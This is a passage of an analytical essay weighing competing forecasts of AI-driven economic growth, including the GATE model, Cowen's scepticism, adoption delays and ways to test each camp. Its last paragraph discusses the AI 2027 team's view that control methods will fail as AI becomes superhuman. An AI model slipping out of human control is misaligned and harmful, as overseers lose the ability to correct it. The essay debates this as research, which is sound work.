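Potlogea and Ho think standard economics already counts against confident scepticism, because GATE builds on a standard growth model and usually gives a large acceleration. They find the position of confident sceptics "very difficult to rationalize", and give the example of someone who sees less than a 1% chance that growth above 30% a year will be possible by the end of the century. They are just as critical of anyone who puts that chance above 99%.

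Potlogea and Ho's argument is strongest against someone who accepts GATE's equations and thinks the remaining human tasks will be enough to keep growth normal. It is much weaker against someone who expects long delays in adoption, which GATE leaves out. Narayanan and Kapoor also do not clearly hold the position Potlogea and Ho criticise. They describe a median outcome and give no probabilities, so a reader could share their forecast and still think there is a 5% chance of explosive growth by 2100.

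But a sceptic who defends a slow forecast by pointing out that GATE leaves out adoption also has to show that the delay in adoption is long. In the earlier example, AI still contributed 4% to 9% a year to growth even when adoption took 14 years to close half of the gap.

Cowen doubts that growth models can be used to answer the question at all. He names Robert Solow's model, in which output depends on capital, labour and technology, and Paul Romer's, in which research produces the technology. Modellers who follow them have to decide how to represent AI. GATE treats it mainly as extra labour, while Acemoglu treats it as a gain in productivity. Cowen thinks AI is partly labour, partly productivity and partly capital, but more like science-fiction technology that has landed in the backyard. The important question is how long people will take to combine it with everything else they do, and he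 says these models can't be used to answer that reliably.

That time is close to what *k* measures, so an extended model could at least be used to pose Cowen's question. He doubts that anyone could choose the right value. If he is right, when a view doesn't fit into GATE, that shows more about GATE than about the view. His objection applies equally to using these models to support a slow forecast, including Acemoglu's very small estimate.

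Cowen forecasts that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, a figure he calls "very much a guess". After 30 years, this would make the economy about 16% larger than it would otherwise be. He bases the forecast partly on American growth, which has rarely been far from 2% a year despite enormous changes in technology. He admits that he can't explain why growth has been so steady. Without an explanation, we can't tell whether the pattern would continue if a technology could do most human work.

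He also notes that market prices don't suggest investors expect a rapid transformation, even though traders know about AI. Potlogea and Ho take similar behaviour, investment far below GATE's optimum, as some evidence that the world is investing too little. Such behaviour can support either view, depending on whether one trusts the investors or the model.

### The six claims and the evidence that would separate them

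The table applies the four-way test from the first section to each claim.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Economic effects take decades | Needs a value outside the published range | Only about one of Davidson's runs in 100 lasts 28 years or more, and the forecast may need 45 |
| 2. Adoption trails capability | Needs a new equation | An adoption rate can link what AI could do to what it does |
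| 3. AI research has its own speed limits | Mostly fits inside the published range | Scarce chips and duplicated work are already inputs, though herding is not |
| 4. People move to new work | Needs a new equation | The models have a fixed list of tasks, but a modeller can add a rate at which new ones appear |
| 5. Ability depends on use and institutions | Needs a new equation in its simple form | Past use can limit what AI can do, but the models have no counterpart for an ability that differs between organisations |
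| 6. AI stays under human control | Has no counterpart | Output can be the same whether an AI system has narrow or wide access |

A disagreement isn't deeply structural just because modeling it requires a new equation. For example, researchers could measure adoption rates and the rate at which new tasks appear, and both can sensibly take intermediate values. The strongest candidates for a lasting difference in structure are control, the stronger form of the claim about institutions, and whether better AI can remove the obstacles to its own use.

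According to the joint statement, both camps think it possible that AI will match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A record benchmark score or a failure at a simple task before then should therefore do little to show which camp is right. The signatories said they were working on measures that would separate their two forecasts.

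Researchers could measure the time between AI becoming capable of transforming a field and output in that field changing. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that their claims about barriers outside the technology will face a much harder test once AI reaches that level of capability. If output then rose sharply within a year or two in several regulated fields, a low *k* would be hard to defend. Researchers could also compare successive AI systems under the same regulations. Faster adoption of the better systems would suggest that capability raises *k*, unless firms had become more familiar with AI in the meantime.

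The useful evidence for claim 5 is how much real-world experience AI needs to become reliable at an unfamiliar job. If each new system needed much less than the last, the AI Futures Project would be right to treat data efficiency as a parameter that improves. If a system that worked well in one hospital had to learn the job almost from scratch in the next, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ability belongs partly to the institution.

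Evidence about the research loop could arrive sooner. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect long timelines should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, or completes several-week software projects on its own. The share of research automated is the more direct test, because the two camps disagree about what happens when AI automates AI research. Even then, the loop would be strong only if progress sped up more than it would from the extra chips and researchers alone.

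An early comparison went against the fast forecast. According to a post on Second Thoughts, the *AI 2027* team reported that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted speed, but estimated that AI was speeding up AI software research by only 17% of the amount predicted for that point. This could mean that the feedback loop is weak or that it is starting late. A late start would change the date of the takeoff but not the structure of the forecast.

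Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about control is the hardest to test in advance. In the joint statement, the *AI 2027* team agrees that methods other than alignment can help control weaker AI, but expects those methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Years of success with weaker systems would therefore fit both views. Frequent failures with weaker systems would count against Narayanan and Kapoor, but strong evidence in their favour could come only from systems powerful enough for a failure to be dangerous.
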